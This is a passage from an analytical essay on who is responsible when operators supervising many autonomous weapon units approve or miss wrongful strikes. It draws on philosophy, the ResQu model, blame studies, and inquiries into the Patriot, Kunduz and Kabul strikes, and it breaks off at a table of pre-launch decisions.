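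Refusing can also be risky for the soldier. In the case of Steven Green, a private named Justin Watt reported the murders while serving alongside the men responsible, and his battalion commander talked about charging him with making a false statement. Schieman thinks Watt did everything he was morally required to do, and probably more. An operator who raises a concern and then gives in to threats of punishment may still have done wrong, but deserves less blame than the superior who made the threats.

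## How much of the responsibility is the operator's

The operator can deserve less blame than the commander without the two dividing a fixed amount of it. An investigator who did divide it might give the commander 50% of the responsibility for the deaths on the bus, the engineer 30% and the operator 20%. But if responsibility were a fixed total, each extra person involved would reduce everyone else's share, and an army could make its soldiers almost blameless by involving enough of them.

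Compensation can be divided in this way because the families are owed a fixed sum, but blame does not have to add up to any total.

### Parfit's rescue missions

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gives a good argument against dividing a joint outcome into equal shares. Rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people can save them by standing on a platform, where their combined weight raises a lift. Nobody else can help. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save fifty other people alone.

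Parfit concludes that when four rescuers are all needed to save a hundred miners, each saves all hundred, with the help of the others. If each were credited with only a quarter of the lives, or 25, it would seem better for one of them to leave and save fifty other people, but then the hundred miners would die.

Dividing credit equally also gives the wrong answer when there are more rescuers than needed. Suppose five people are available to save the miners, only four are needed, and one of the five could save ten people elsewhere. Staying would earn that person credit for twenty lives, but the ten people would die and no more miners would be saved. Parfit's rule is to compare what happens if a person acts with what would have happened otherwise.

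Parfit's argument is about benefit and harm, but it also works against dividing up blame. Suppose the commander could have saved every passenger on the bus by assigning fewer units, the engineer could have done so by setting a higher threshold, and the operator could have done so by stopping the attack. If a fourth person had also been careless, the failures of these three would have been no less serious.

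Sometimes no single person's act changes the outcome. In another of Parfit's examples, two people shoot a man, and either shot would have killed him. It would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, even though each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The same reasoning applies to two operators who each knowingly send a missile at the same bus.

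### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, calls a related difficulty "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to ask what each person contributed to the outcome and whether they acted voluntarily.

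A well-known example is the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in March 1987 after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, the officer who should have checked them had gone to the bridge, and the captain had no warning light to show they were open. Managers had turned down captains' requests for such a light. A manslaughter trial of the company and several of its staff collapsed in 1990, largely because the prosecution could not show that the danger had been obvious to the defendants.

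On Thompson's approach, each person's blame depends on what they did, knew and could have done, and is not a share of a fixed total. The managers could have provided a light, but their failure to do so does not reduce the blame of the crewman who fell asleep, because he could have stayed awake.

The same approach explains why an overloaded operator can be less responsible than one with time to look. An operator with four seconds to recognise a bus has little control and little knowledge, whether or not anyone else is at fault. Suppose the army has taken every reasonable precaution, but lightning destroys a second control station and its units pass to the operator. That operator has the same excuse as one whose commander assigned too many units.

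A commander's carelessness therefore does not excuse an operator who had enough time. If the operator recognises the bus and approves the attack anyway, the commander's carelessness in assigning twenty units does not reduce the operator's blame, and both can be fully responsible for the deaths.

### The ResQu model

An investigator may still want to know how much an operator's decisions influence what a system does. The engineers Nir Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this. They distinguish *role responsibility*, meaning the duties an organisation gives someone, from *causal responsibility*, meaning that person's actual contribution to the outcome. Their model measures only the second. It uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

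Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

- Z is the action the whole system takes, such as attacking or not attacking.
- Y₁ to Yₘ are the automation's measurements of *m* features of the situation, such as an object's heat and speed.
- Yₐ is the automation's analysis of those measurements, for example that the object is probably a tank.
- Yₛ is the action the automation selects.
- H(Z) is the entropy of Z, or how uncertain the system's action is before anyone knows what the automation has done. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability of each possible action by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adds the results and reverses the sign. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1.
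- The slash inside the brackets means "given". The top of the fraction is therefore the uncertainty that remains about Z once everything the automation measured, concluded and selected is known.

The model attributes this remaining uncertainty to the human. A score of 0 means the automation's output completely determines the action, and a score of 1 means the action is independent of that output.

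When a weapon labels each object as a target or not and an operator makes the final choice, the formula reduces to Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y) ÷ H(Z), where Y is the label.

Suppose the software examines 100 objects and labels 50 of them as targets. An operator who approves all 50 attacks, and orders no others, scores 0 because the outcome always matches the label. A more careful operator reviews all 50 and rejects 10. Of the objects labelled as targets, 80% are attacked and 20% are not, which gives an entropy of 0.72. None of the other 50 are attacked, so their entropy is 0 and the average across all 100 objects is 0.36. Overall, the system attacks 40 of the 100 objects, so the entropy H(Z) is 0.97. The careful operator's score is 0.36 ÷ 0.97, or about 37%.

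Douer and Meyer's model has one human and one automated system, but the example can be extended to more units. On the earlier figures, an operator with twenty units has time to review 13 targets in every 20. If the operator rejects one in five of those and the other seven attacks go ahead unreviewed, the operator's responsibility score falls to about 28%. With a hundred units, it falls to about 9%, even though the operator's job title and stop button are the same as with one unit.

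Better software can reduce the operator's responsibility score even when the operator has plenty of time. Douer and Meyer analyse a simplified weapon whose operator is perfectly rational and knows how reliable the software is. When the software is more than twice as good as the operator at distinguishing targets, the operator's score drops below 20%, because following the software's advice makes sense. The score rises again if the operator and the designers disagree strongly about which mistakes are worse, for instance if the operator cares much more about sparing civilians. Douer and Meyer therefore think simple demands to keep a human "in the loop" may be misleading.

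One model can give approval and veto modes the same score, but it leaves out time. That omission is serious because an operator supervising twenty units will miss some alerts.

### Contributing nothing can be a fault

One objection to using this score as a measure of blame is that an operator can lower it by being lazy. Suppose an operator has four units and plenty of time, but approves every target without looking. The score is 0, yet the operator is seriously at fault because their job was to make a difference to the outcome and they chose not to.

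The score does not measure the quality of a decision either. An operator who carefully reviews all 50 targets and correctly agrees with the software each time also scores 0. An operator who tosses a coin for each target, approving about half, scores about 62%, well above the careful operator who rejected ten.

Douer and Meyer can reply that they never set out to measure blame. Their model calculates an average over many decisions, mainly to help designers and policymakers, and cannot establish who was at fault for a particular strike. It is useful for showing when an organisation has given someone a duty without the influence needed to perform it. Douer and Meyer worry that such a person may face unjustified legal liability and may blame themselves for harm they did little to cause.

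This is a good reply, provided the investigator finds out why the score is low. One way is to compare the operator's score with what a careful person could have scored using the same software, in the same time and with the same number of units. If a careful person would have scored 37% and the operator scored 0%, the operator may have been approving targets by routine. If nobody could have scored above 9%, the investigator should look at whoever designed the system or chose the number of units per operator.

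The records must also include objects that the software did not label as targets. If they include only objects labeled as targets, and the operator approved them all, H(Z) is 0 and the formula is undefined.

### How responsible people feel

Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on people in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. In the larger of their two experiments, 60 students played factory inspectors who had to reject defective items. Each item was a rectangle on a screen, and defective items tended to be longer than intact ones. A red or green light showed how an automated aid had classified the item.

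Each student used two aids, one that was right 87% of the time and one that was right 69% of the time. The researchers also made the rectangles easier to tell apart for half the students. The students then answered questions about how much they had contributed themselves, which gave a score from 1 to 7.

| Student's own ability | Aid | Contribution the model predicted | Measured contribution | How much students felt they contributed (1–7) |
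|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Lower | More accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Higher | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Higher | More accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The weaker students with the better aid differed most from the prediction. They should have followed it almost always, but they overestimated their own ability and often overruled the aid. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light, so a larger human contribution does not always improve the result.

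Students' sense of their own contribution followed the measured figures fairly closely, but it depended most on how good they thought the aid was and less on how much they had actually contributed. An operator might likewise feel less responsible because the software seems impressive, even if the operator's own choices still matter a great deal. This extrapolates from students who sorted rectangles one at a time, with no lives at stake and no other units to watch.

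### Whom observers blame

The public may judge a strike very differently than a philosopher would. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's example in which a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants read that the pilot was human, and others that it was an AI system able to make its own decisions.

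Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was an AI or a human. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human pilot, but still rated its responsibility above the middle of the scale on average. They held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI, though less responsible than the human pilot. The average responsibility rating for the general and pilot together hardly changed.

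This looks as though people were moving a fixed amount of blame from the pilot to the general. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies covering driving, medicine and military decisions, with 628 participants in total. One study found a similar pattern: when participants blamed either the human or the machine more, they blamed the other less. So observers may divide blame into shares, even though Parfit's argument gives good reason not to. A manufacturer could take advantage of this by drawing attention to the operator's mistake, and an army could by drawing attention to the software's.

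Kneer and Christen's scenario has no operator supervising the AI. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) studied a closer case in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*. In three survey experiments with a representative sample of the American public, they found that people blamed a drone's operator less for mistakenly killing civilians when the drone was more autonomous. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, an experiment on legal decisions, the average rating of human responsibility also fell as the AI's role grew, from 5.6 to 3.9 out of 7.

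But an operator who is blamed less can still be blamed too much. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people hold drivers responsible even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) finds that when a human and a machine share the driving, people blame a machine less than a human for failing to step in and correct the other's mistake. It suggests that the same may be true of military personnel who work with machines. If so, veto mode exposes the operator to this kind of blame, because the operator's whole task is to step in.

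Researchers call the person nearest an automated system a *moral crumple zone* when that person takes the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Longo warns that this tends to happen with drone swarms when an organisation has not made clear who is responsible for what. The warning concerns several units at once, but it comes from a review of other people's research.

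None of these experiments measured how blame changes with the number of units per operator. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the operator supervised one unit and had thirty seconds to decide, and others that the operator supervised twenty units and had four seconds. People might excuse the busier operator, or they might overlook the workload, especially if an army's first statement said only that a soldier had been supervising the attack.

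### Guilt and moral injury

Operators also judge themselves. *Moral injury* is lasting psychological harm from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. It can involve guilt, shame or a sense of betrayal by superiors. Like the remorse Longo describes, it can occur even if the person did nothing wrong.

Supervising more units might ease this guilt or worsen it. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* describes an experiment in which about 40 people either gave orders affecting a victim or passed on someone else's. They rated their responsibility at about 81% when they commanded a human, 82% when they commanded a robot, and 56% when they were intermediaries. An operator who mostly passes on the software's recommendations might feel like an intermediary, but one who launched all twenty units might feel like a commander, and so feel responsible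 for attacks that nobody could have reviewed in time.

These are extrapolations, since the experiment did not test people supervising several units at once, and its intermediaries passed on another person's orders. Operators may also react differently once they know how an attack happened. An operator who learns from the logs that only four seconds remained may still grieve for the passengers, but has less reason to believe that paying closer attention would have saved them.

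## Investigating a wrongful strike, with one case at four ratios

Operators can learn how little time they had only if someone investigates the strike properly. Armed forces have published detailed findings on four mistaken attacks. None involved one person supervising many armed units, but in each case people relied on software, video or distant colleagues to identify their targets.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

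In the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, the Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The jet did not answer an electronic request to identify itself, and the battery's crew fired under their rules for self-defence.

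The RAF inquiry listed eight contributory factors. One was the criteria the Patriot's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq, and they were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. This crew knew little about other aircraft nearby because its battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Tornado's identification equipment had also failed, probably without any warning in the cockpit. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

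Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". American investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake, as did a second battery after it. Each report made the others "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The agreement between the batteries and the command centre was weaker evidence than it seemed, as it is with units that share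 software.

The military again disciplined no one, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, said he did not hold them responsible.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, looked for causes beyond the crews. The Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Patriots operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but nearly everything in the sky was friendly. With so many friendly aircraft to observe, even very rare mistakes could cause deaths. The board recommended giving operators more control.

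It was also "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed the identification system, which had performed poorly in many training exercises. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an army briefing that found the army had trained Patriot officers for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had atrophied. So people in the armed forces had reason to expect trouble before the war, but neither the board nor the RAF inquiry publicly named anyone who should have acted on it.

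A similar accident happened in December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also attributes the mistake to many problems, some of them systemic.

### The Kunduz hospital

The American attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz in 2015 led to much more disciplinary action. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) describes how the crew of an AC-130 gunship watched the hospital for 68 minutes and then fired 211 rounds at it in half an hour. The intended target was a Taliban-controlled building about 400 metres away.

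The hospital had been on the military's no-strike list for almost a year, and at least 35 people had received its coordinates by email. A headquarters emailed them to the aircraft before take-off, but the file never arrived and nobody checked whether it had. A minute before firing, the crew reported their target's coordinates to headquarters, but nobody there plotted them on a map. According to Just Security, a sensor operator on the aircraft had also raised doubts because the threat the ground commander described did not match what the crew could see.

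MSF staff began telephoning American officials about 11 minutes after the first round. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, their message passed through several levels of command before the ground commander stopped the attack, about 19 minutes later. One headquarters asked the crew about the target but didn't order them to stop, and the crew kept firing for another eight minutes.

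The investigators blamed "leadership failures at many levels". They found that the ground commander and the aircraft commander each had a duty to know that the compound was protected, and the means to find out. They singled out the conduct of 16 people, including a general. U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) lists the penalties, which included removal from command, written reprimands and retraining. Central Command also blamed equipment failures, poor procedures and fatigue.

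The Pentagon accepted that some personnel involved in the Kunduz hospital strike had broken the law of war, but said that the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. The Intercept's *Pentagon denies war crimes allegations in Kunduz hospital killings* (2016) points out that this position is legally difficult. Human Rights Watch's *Pentagon hospital attack report falls short* (2016) calls the findings a "litany of recklessness" and complains that the published version conceals what the investigators recommended. The disagreement is partly about the mental state required for this crime, since some courts accept recklessness and the ICC probably does not.

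General John Campbell, who had ordered the inquiry, rejected some of its broader findings as "unrelated to the proximate cause of the strike". In a case of overload, that would be a mistake, because an investigator who looks only at the proximate cause will find an operator who missed an alert and may never ask who set the ratio. But Campbell did adopt a useful recommendation that each headquarters accept the risk that comes with its power to approve operations, instead of keeping the power and "delegating the risk to subordinate units". A headquarters that assigns twenty unmanned units to one sergeant and then blames the sergeant for the results is delegating the risk in this way.

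### The drone strike in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone strike killed three men and seven children. US forces had been watching a car for eight hours and believed that the driver, an aid worker named Ahmadi, was about to attack the airport. A bombing there three days earlier had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, investigated the strike. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), he concluded that the people involved believed the car was a threat and that they did not break the law. He attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. A child was visible on the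 video two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed at the time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*.

Said describes "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved" in Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). He left any discipline to commanders. The two generals who reviewed his findings recommended procedural changes and no punishments, and the defense secretary accepted their advice. Kirby explained that the strike did not result from negligence, misconduct or poor leadership, according to the Department of Defense transcript *Pentagon Press Secretary John F. Kirby Holds a Press Briefing*.

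Said's full report is classified, so outsiders cannot check how he reached these conclusions. Central Command began its own investigation shortly after the strike but never finished it. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) explains that the newspaper had to sue to obtain 66 partly redacted pages. According to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, the documents show that the command knew on the day of the strike that civilians might have been killed.

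Lack of time explains the Kunduz and Kabul strikes less well than the Patriot cases. The gunship's crew watched the wrong building for more than an hour, and several people followed Ahmadi's car for most of a day. A low ratio gives an operator the chance to look carefully, but people can look for a long time and still see what they expect.

### Blaming the nearest person, or nobody

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a nearby human who takes the blame when a system fails. She points out that, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

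One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they reacted wrongly. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion and gave less attention to the sensors, which Airbus had already begun to replace on other aircraft because of problems with ice.

Elish also points out that, under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the only failure under the rules is the pilot's. Veto mode can have the same effect. If a contract requires a 30-second warning and the unit gives one, the manufacturer can truthfully report that the system worked, even if the operator was answering many other warnings at the time.

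Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software fault. Its technicians largely escaped blame because they could not see the fault and because, by the time the accidents became widely known, months of inquiry had traced them to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly just after a highly publicised accident. An army should therefore avoid describing the operator's part in a strike until it knows how many units the operator was supervising.

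The official inquiries into the Patriot and Kabul strikes came closer to the opposite error of blaming nobody. An armed force that investigates itself has reasons to protect both its people and its equipment, and it can do so by using a phrase such as "process breakdown".

It may have been fair not to punish the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, since they had a minute to decide and followed their rules. After finding that the crew was not at fault, investigators should have examined the conduct of the people who wrote those rules and those who approved missile-identification criteria that a landing jet could also meet. These people may have had good excuses too, but investigators would have had to identify them before judging their excuses.

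The Kunduz inquiry shows that an armed force can do better. Investigators considered equipment failures and still examined individual conduct, from the aircrew up to a general. The inquiry's weakness was secrecy about the recommendations and about who received which penalty.

For every wrongful strike, the investigator should ask whether a careful person in the operator's place would have acted differently, and who could have given the operator a better chance of preventing it. The answers can change a great deal with the ratio of units to operators, even when the victims and the software are the same.

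### A farm truck at four ratios

In a hypothetical case, an unmanned unit is patrolling farmland near a front line when its software classifies a farm truck as a military vehicle. The unit proposes a strike, and the strike goes ahead and kills a family. The software, road and truck are the same in all four versions of the case, but the operator is supervising one unit, four, twenty or a hundred.

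As in the earlier examples, each unit proposes a strike every 20 minutes and a careful review takes 90 seconds, so reviewing each unit's proposals takes 7.5% of the operator's time.

To find the risk of a mistake, assume that 1% of proposed strikes are wrong, that the errors are independent of one another, and that the operator's review catches none of them. A unit makes three proposals an hour, so with N units the chance that at least one proposal in an hour is wrong is:

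P = 1 − 0.99³ᴺ

| Units per operator | Proposals per hour | Average time for each | Review load | Chance of at least one wrong proposal in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20 minutes | 7.5% | 3% |
| 4 | 12 | 5 minutes | 30% | 11% |
| 20 | 60 | 1 minute | 150% | 45% |
| 100 | 300 | 12 seconds | 750% | 95% |

If every proposal goes ahead, these are also the chances of at least one wrongful strike. Assuming that review catches nothing is pessimistic, but it shows the effect of numbers alone. For the truck, the investigator has to find out what a careful review would have shown. Suppose that about 70 seconds after the unit proposed the strike, its video showed two children climbing onto the hay in the back. A 90-second review would have revealed them.

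### The same 12 seconds in approval mode

Suppose all four operators work in approval mode, and each looks at the truck for 12 seconds before approving the strike. An investigator should not judge them the same way, even though they did the same thing.

The operator with one unit had nothing else to review and no other proposal due for 20 minutes. Unless there was some other emergency, a 12-second review was careless.

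With four units, hurrying was probably careless too, but the investigator should check the log for other requests. The other three units take up 22.5% of the operator's time, so if requests come at random, more than one in five will arrive during another review. An operator who hurried because two strikes needed a decision at the same time has a better excuse than one who was bored, but the excuse is limited because the second request could have waited.

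With twenty units, the operator cannot review every target carefully, but approval mode does not require the operator to approve any of them. The operator could have carefully reviewed 40 proposals in an hour and let the other 20 lapse. Approving the truck after 12 seconds was therefore still a choice, and the investigator needs to know what the commander had told the operator to do. If the orders allowed proposals to lapse, the operator is at fault. If the commander demanded an answer to every proposal within a minute, the operator has a much better excuse, and the investigator should seriously consider whether the commander is at fault.

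With a hundred units, an operator who tries to answer every request has an average of 12 seconds for each, and makes 300 decisions about killing in an hour without a pause. Here too, the operator could instead review 40 targets carefully and ignore the other 260. A commander who expects all 300 answers has in effect asked the operator not to review the targets.

Approval mode therefore limits the harm as long as the operator is allowed to work slowly. If a careful operator approves 40 strikes in an hour and misses every error among them, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is about 33%. That chance is the same with a hundred units as with twenty, because the extra proposals lapse. The force loses some lawful targets when the operator is overloaded, but the overload does not increase the number of civilians killed.

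### Why forces leave approval mode

That limit is also why a force will want to change modes. An operator who does nothing else can carefully review the proposals of about 13 units. Units beyond that add to the force's costs but produce hardly any extra strikes. With twenty units, a third of the proposals lapse, and with a hundred, 87% do.

The force could hire more people. Twelve operators could divide the hundred units and keep each operator's review load below 70%, but a force that bought the units because it was short of soldiers will not want to do that. Jamming can also block a unit's request for approval, and a unit defending a ship may have to fire before anyone can complete a review.

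Veto mode removes the limit because strikes the operator has no time to review go ahead, whereas in approval mode they lapse. Suppose an operator carefully reviews 40 proposals an hour, with a veto window long enough to do so. With twenty units, the other 20 strikes go ahead unseen each hour. With a hundred units, 260 do. If the strike on the farm truck is among them, the log will contain a warning and no veto, and a careless investigator could mistake this for a decision to let the family die.

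In delegated mode the units no longer need the operator's approval, so the operator's review load falls to zero. The operator's logged workload would then be lower with a hundred units than it was with one. The investigator should not conclude that the overload has gone away, because the same 300 targets an hour still need a judgement that nobody is making.

### Errors that anyone could predict and nobody sees

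As the ratio rises, the commander can more easily predict that some wrongful strike will happen, but the operator finds it harder to notice the particular one. With one unit, the commander can reasonably expect an hour without a mistake, and the operator has time to look for the children on the hay. With a hundred units, the commander should expect about three wrongful strikes an hour if every proposal goes ahead, and the operator may not know that the truck exists.

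Careful review makes less difference as the number of units grows. Suppose that it catches half of the errors and that unreviewed strikes go ahead. The hourly chance of at least one wrongful strike is then about 1.5% with one unit and 6% with four, roughly half the earlier figures. With twenty units it falls from 45% to 33%. With a hundred it falls only from 95% to 94%, because the operator reviews so few of the targets.

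However, the 95% alone does not prove that the commander was reckless. Four units make as many proposals in 25 hours as a hundred units make in one hour, and a force of 25 operators with four units each makes the same number in an hour.

A better measure is how many wrongful strikes a practical alternative would have prevented. If careful review catches half of the errors, one operator with a hundred units should expect about 2.8 wrongful strikes an hour, while twenty-five operators with four units each should expect a total of 1.5 from the same 300 proposals. By using one operator, the commander has accepted about 1.3 more wrongful strikes an hour. That is strong evidence against the commander if the other operators were available. If not, the comparison should be with flying fewer units.

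The 1% error rate also depends on the mix of vehicles in the area, not only on the software. The Patriots had trouble partly because friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles, and civilian trucks can outnumber military ones in the same way. Suppose the software recognises 90% of military vehicles and mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a military one. In an area with 100 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it will propose 90 correct strikes and one wrong one, an error rate of about 1%. If all but 10 of the military vehicles leave, it will propose nine correct strikes and one wrong one, an error rate of 10%.

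At that rate, an operator with four units faces a 72% chance of at least one wrong proposal in an hour, which is higher than the chance with twenty units in the first area. A sensible ratio can therefore become dangerous within days if the enemy withdraws and farmers return, so an investigator should ask when the commander last checked what was on the roads.

Errors by units that share software are not independent, so more hours would pass without a mistake than if they were independent, but a bad hour could include several. After the first family dies, the commander should find out whether other units are following similar trucks.

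### Findings at each ratio

The table applies the legal tests and moral arguments from earlier sections to the strike on the farm truck. For each ratio, it assumes the mode a force would be tempted to choose. With one unit or four, the operator approved the strike after 12 seconds, although there was time for a full review. With twenty, the veto window closed while the operator was carefully reviewing another target, and with a hundred, nobody saw the truck.

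In every version, nobody wanted to kill civilians, and everyone who saw the truck honestly took it for a military vehicle. The commander knew the review load and that families used the road, and could have called on more operators. The officials who approved the system had disclosed its error rate but had tested it with at most four units per operator. An asterisk marks a finding that lawyers or philosophers would contest.

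| | 1 unit, approval mode | 4 units, approval mode | 20 units, veto mode | 100 units, delegated mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, law | Dereliction of duty for skipping the review | Dereliction of duty, unless another urgent request explains the hurry | Probably no offence | Probably no offence |
| Operator, ethics | To blame for a careless look | To blame, with the same possible excuse | Not to blame for missing the truck, but perhaps for accepting the ratio* | Not to blame for missing the truck, but perhaps for launching the units* |
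| Commander, law | No offence | No offence | Dereliction of duty, and a war crime only where recklessness is enough* | As with twenty units, with stronger evidence of recklessness* |
| Commander, ethics | Not to blame for the ratio | Not to blame for the ratio | To blame for a risk that more operators would have reduced | To blame for letting strikes near families go unchecked* |
| Officials, law | No offence | No offence | Discipline for approving an untested ratio | Discipline for approving an untested ratio and mode |
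| Officials, ethics | Little or no blame | Little or no blame | To blame for approving a ratio without evidence | To blame for approving a ratio and mode without evidence |
| State, law | Reparation if the hurried review breached the duty to take precautions* | Reparation on the same condition* | Reparation more likely, because more operators were available* | Reparation more likely, for the same reason* |
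| State, ethics | Owes the family an explanation and compensation* | The same* | The same* | The same* |

The operator is at greatest risk of punishment with one unit or four, and punishment is also fairest in those cases. With twenty, a force may still accuse the operator of ignoring the alert, because the log contains a warning and no answer. The finding of "probably no offence" depends on evidence that the operator was busy with another careful review, so the investigator has to preserve the records for all twenty units, not only the one that fired.

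If approval mode stayed in use at twenty or a hundred units, the operator would have approved the strike on the truck and would have to explain why they did not let the proposal lapse. An order to answer every proposal would be a good explanation ethically, but legally it might only reduce the penalty.

Courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Even where it is, the commander's lawyer would argue that knowing the error rate is different from knowing of a real risk that this target was civilian. That argument is weaker here because the commander knew that families used this road. Command responsibility is unlikely to help the prosecutor, because the operator committed no war crime.

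Some people would also contest the moral finding against the commander in delegated mode. They could draw on Heller's argument about accuracy. If soldiers would have attacked the wrong vehicle 3% of the time, software that does so 1% of the time has spared several families. That would be a good reason to use the software, but not to leave out human review if review would have caught further errors and operators were available to do it.

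Whether operators are to blame for accepting the ratio depends on what they knew and whether they could have refused it. A newly trained soldier who trusted the army's approval of twenty units has done little wrong. An experienced operator who failed to keep up with twenty the week before and said nothing has a weaker excuse.

A state does not necessarily break the law of war through an honest mistake, so in each version the family's lawyer would have to show that it failed to take a feasible precaution. That precaution was the other 78 seconds of the review when the operator supervised one unit, and a second operator when there were twenty. The moral entry is contested because some writers, such as Abraham, distinguish losses from wrongs and would not require the state to pay for every lawful mistake. The family has a stronger claim to an explanation than to money, because only the army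 has the records.

### If someone ignored an overload warning

In a variation of the case, the operator has twenty units in veto mode, and half an hour before the strike the control software displays a message that targets are passing unreviewed. Nobody acts on it. How this affects each person's responsibility depends on who received the message.

Suppose the operator forwarded the warning to the commander, who read it and replied that the mission should continue. A prosecutor would have a much easier case against the commander for dereliction of duty, and better evidence of recklessness in courts that accept recklessness as sufficient. The state would also find it harder to argue that it took every feasible precaution, because half an hour was enough time to switch to approval mode or order some of the units back. Command responsibility would still probably fail, because it requires a war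 crime by the operator and the warning does not establish one.

The operator is less to blame because they reported the problem. But if they had a control that stopped all unreviewed strikes, and permission to use it, they should have used it while waiting for a reply.

If the operator dismissed the message and told nobody, the findings would place more responsibility on the operator, who knew that strikes were going ahead unseen and withheld from the commander the one fact that might have changed the orders. That could justify discipline even though the operator never saw the truck. The commander would still have to explain the original ratio, because the review load was known before the mission.

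People can also fail to act on a warning or pass it on. In Kunduz, the crew reported the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters where nobody plotted them, and MSF's calls took many minutes to produce an order to stop. If a staff officer received the overload message and did not pass it on, the investigator should ask whether that officer's job was to act, to tell the commander or just to keep the log. If nobody had decided this, whoever organised the headquarters bears some responsibility.

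The investigator should also count how often the warning had appeared before. If it had appeared 40 times that week, including on quiet days with no proposals waiting, the commander's failure to react would be easier to understand, and the people who designed the warning or left it uncorrected would have more to explain. If it had appeared only once before, on the day another unit destroyed a civilian vehicle, the commander would have almost no excuse.

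If the operator were supervising one unit or four, careful reviews would take at most 30% of their time, so targets should not be passing unreviewed. The same message would instead mean that either the software is wrong or the operator is exhausted, distracted or away from the screen. The commander should find out which before the next proposal arrives.

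## Assigning responsibility before the mission

A commander can decide before launch who must act on an overload warning and what the units will do until that person responds. The units' operating mode, the number of units per soldier and the limits of the mission are also easier to set before the mission than during an attack. For each decision, the legal adviser should ask whether someone will still be able to take the legally required precautions. For small drone teams without a lawyer, headquarters should write a standing order with only a few blanks for the team to fill in.

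### Six decisions before launch

| Decision | Reason | Military cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
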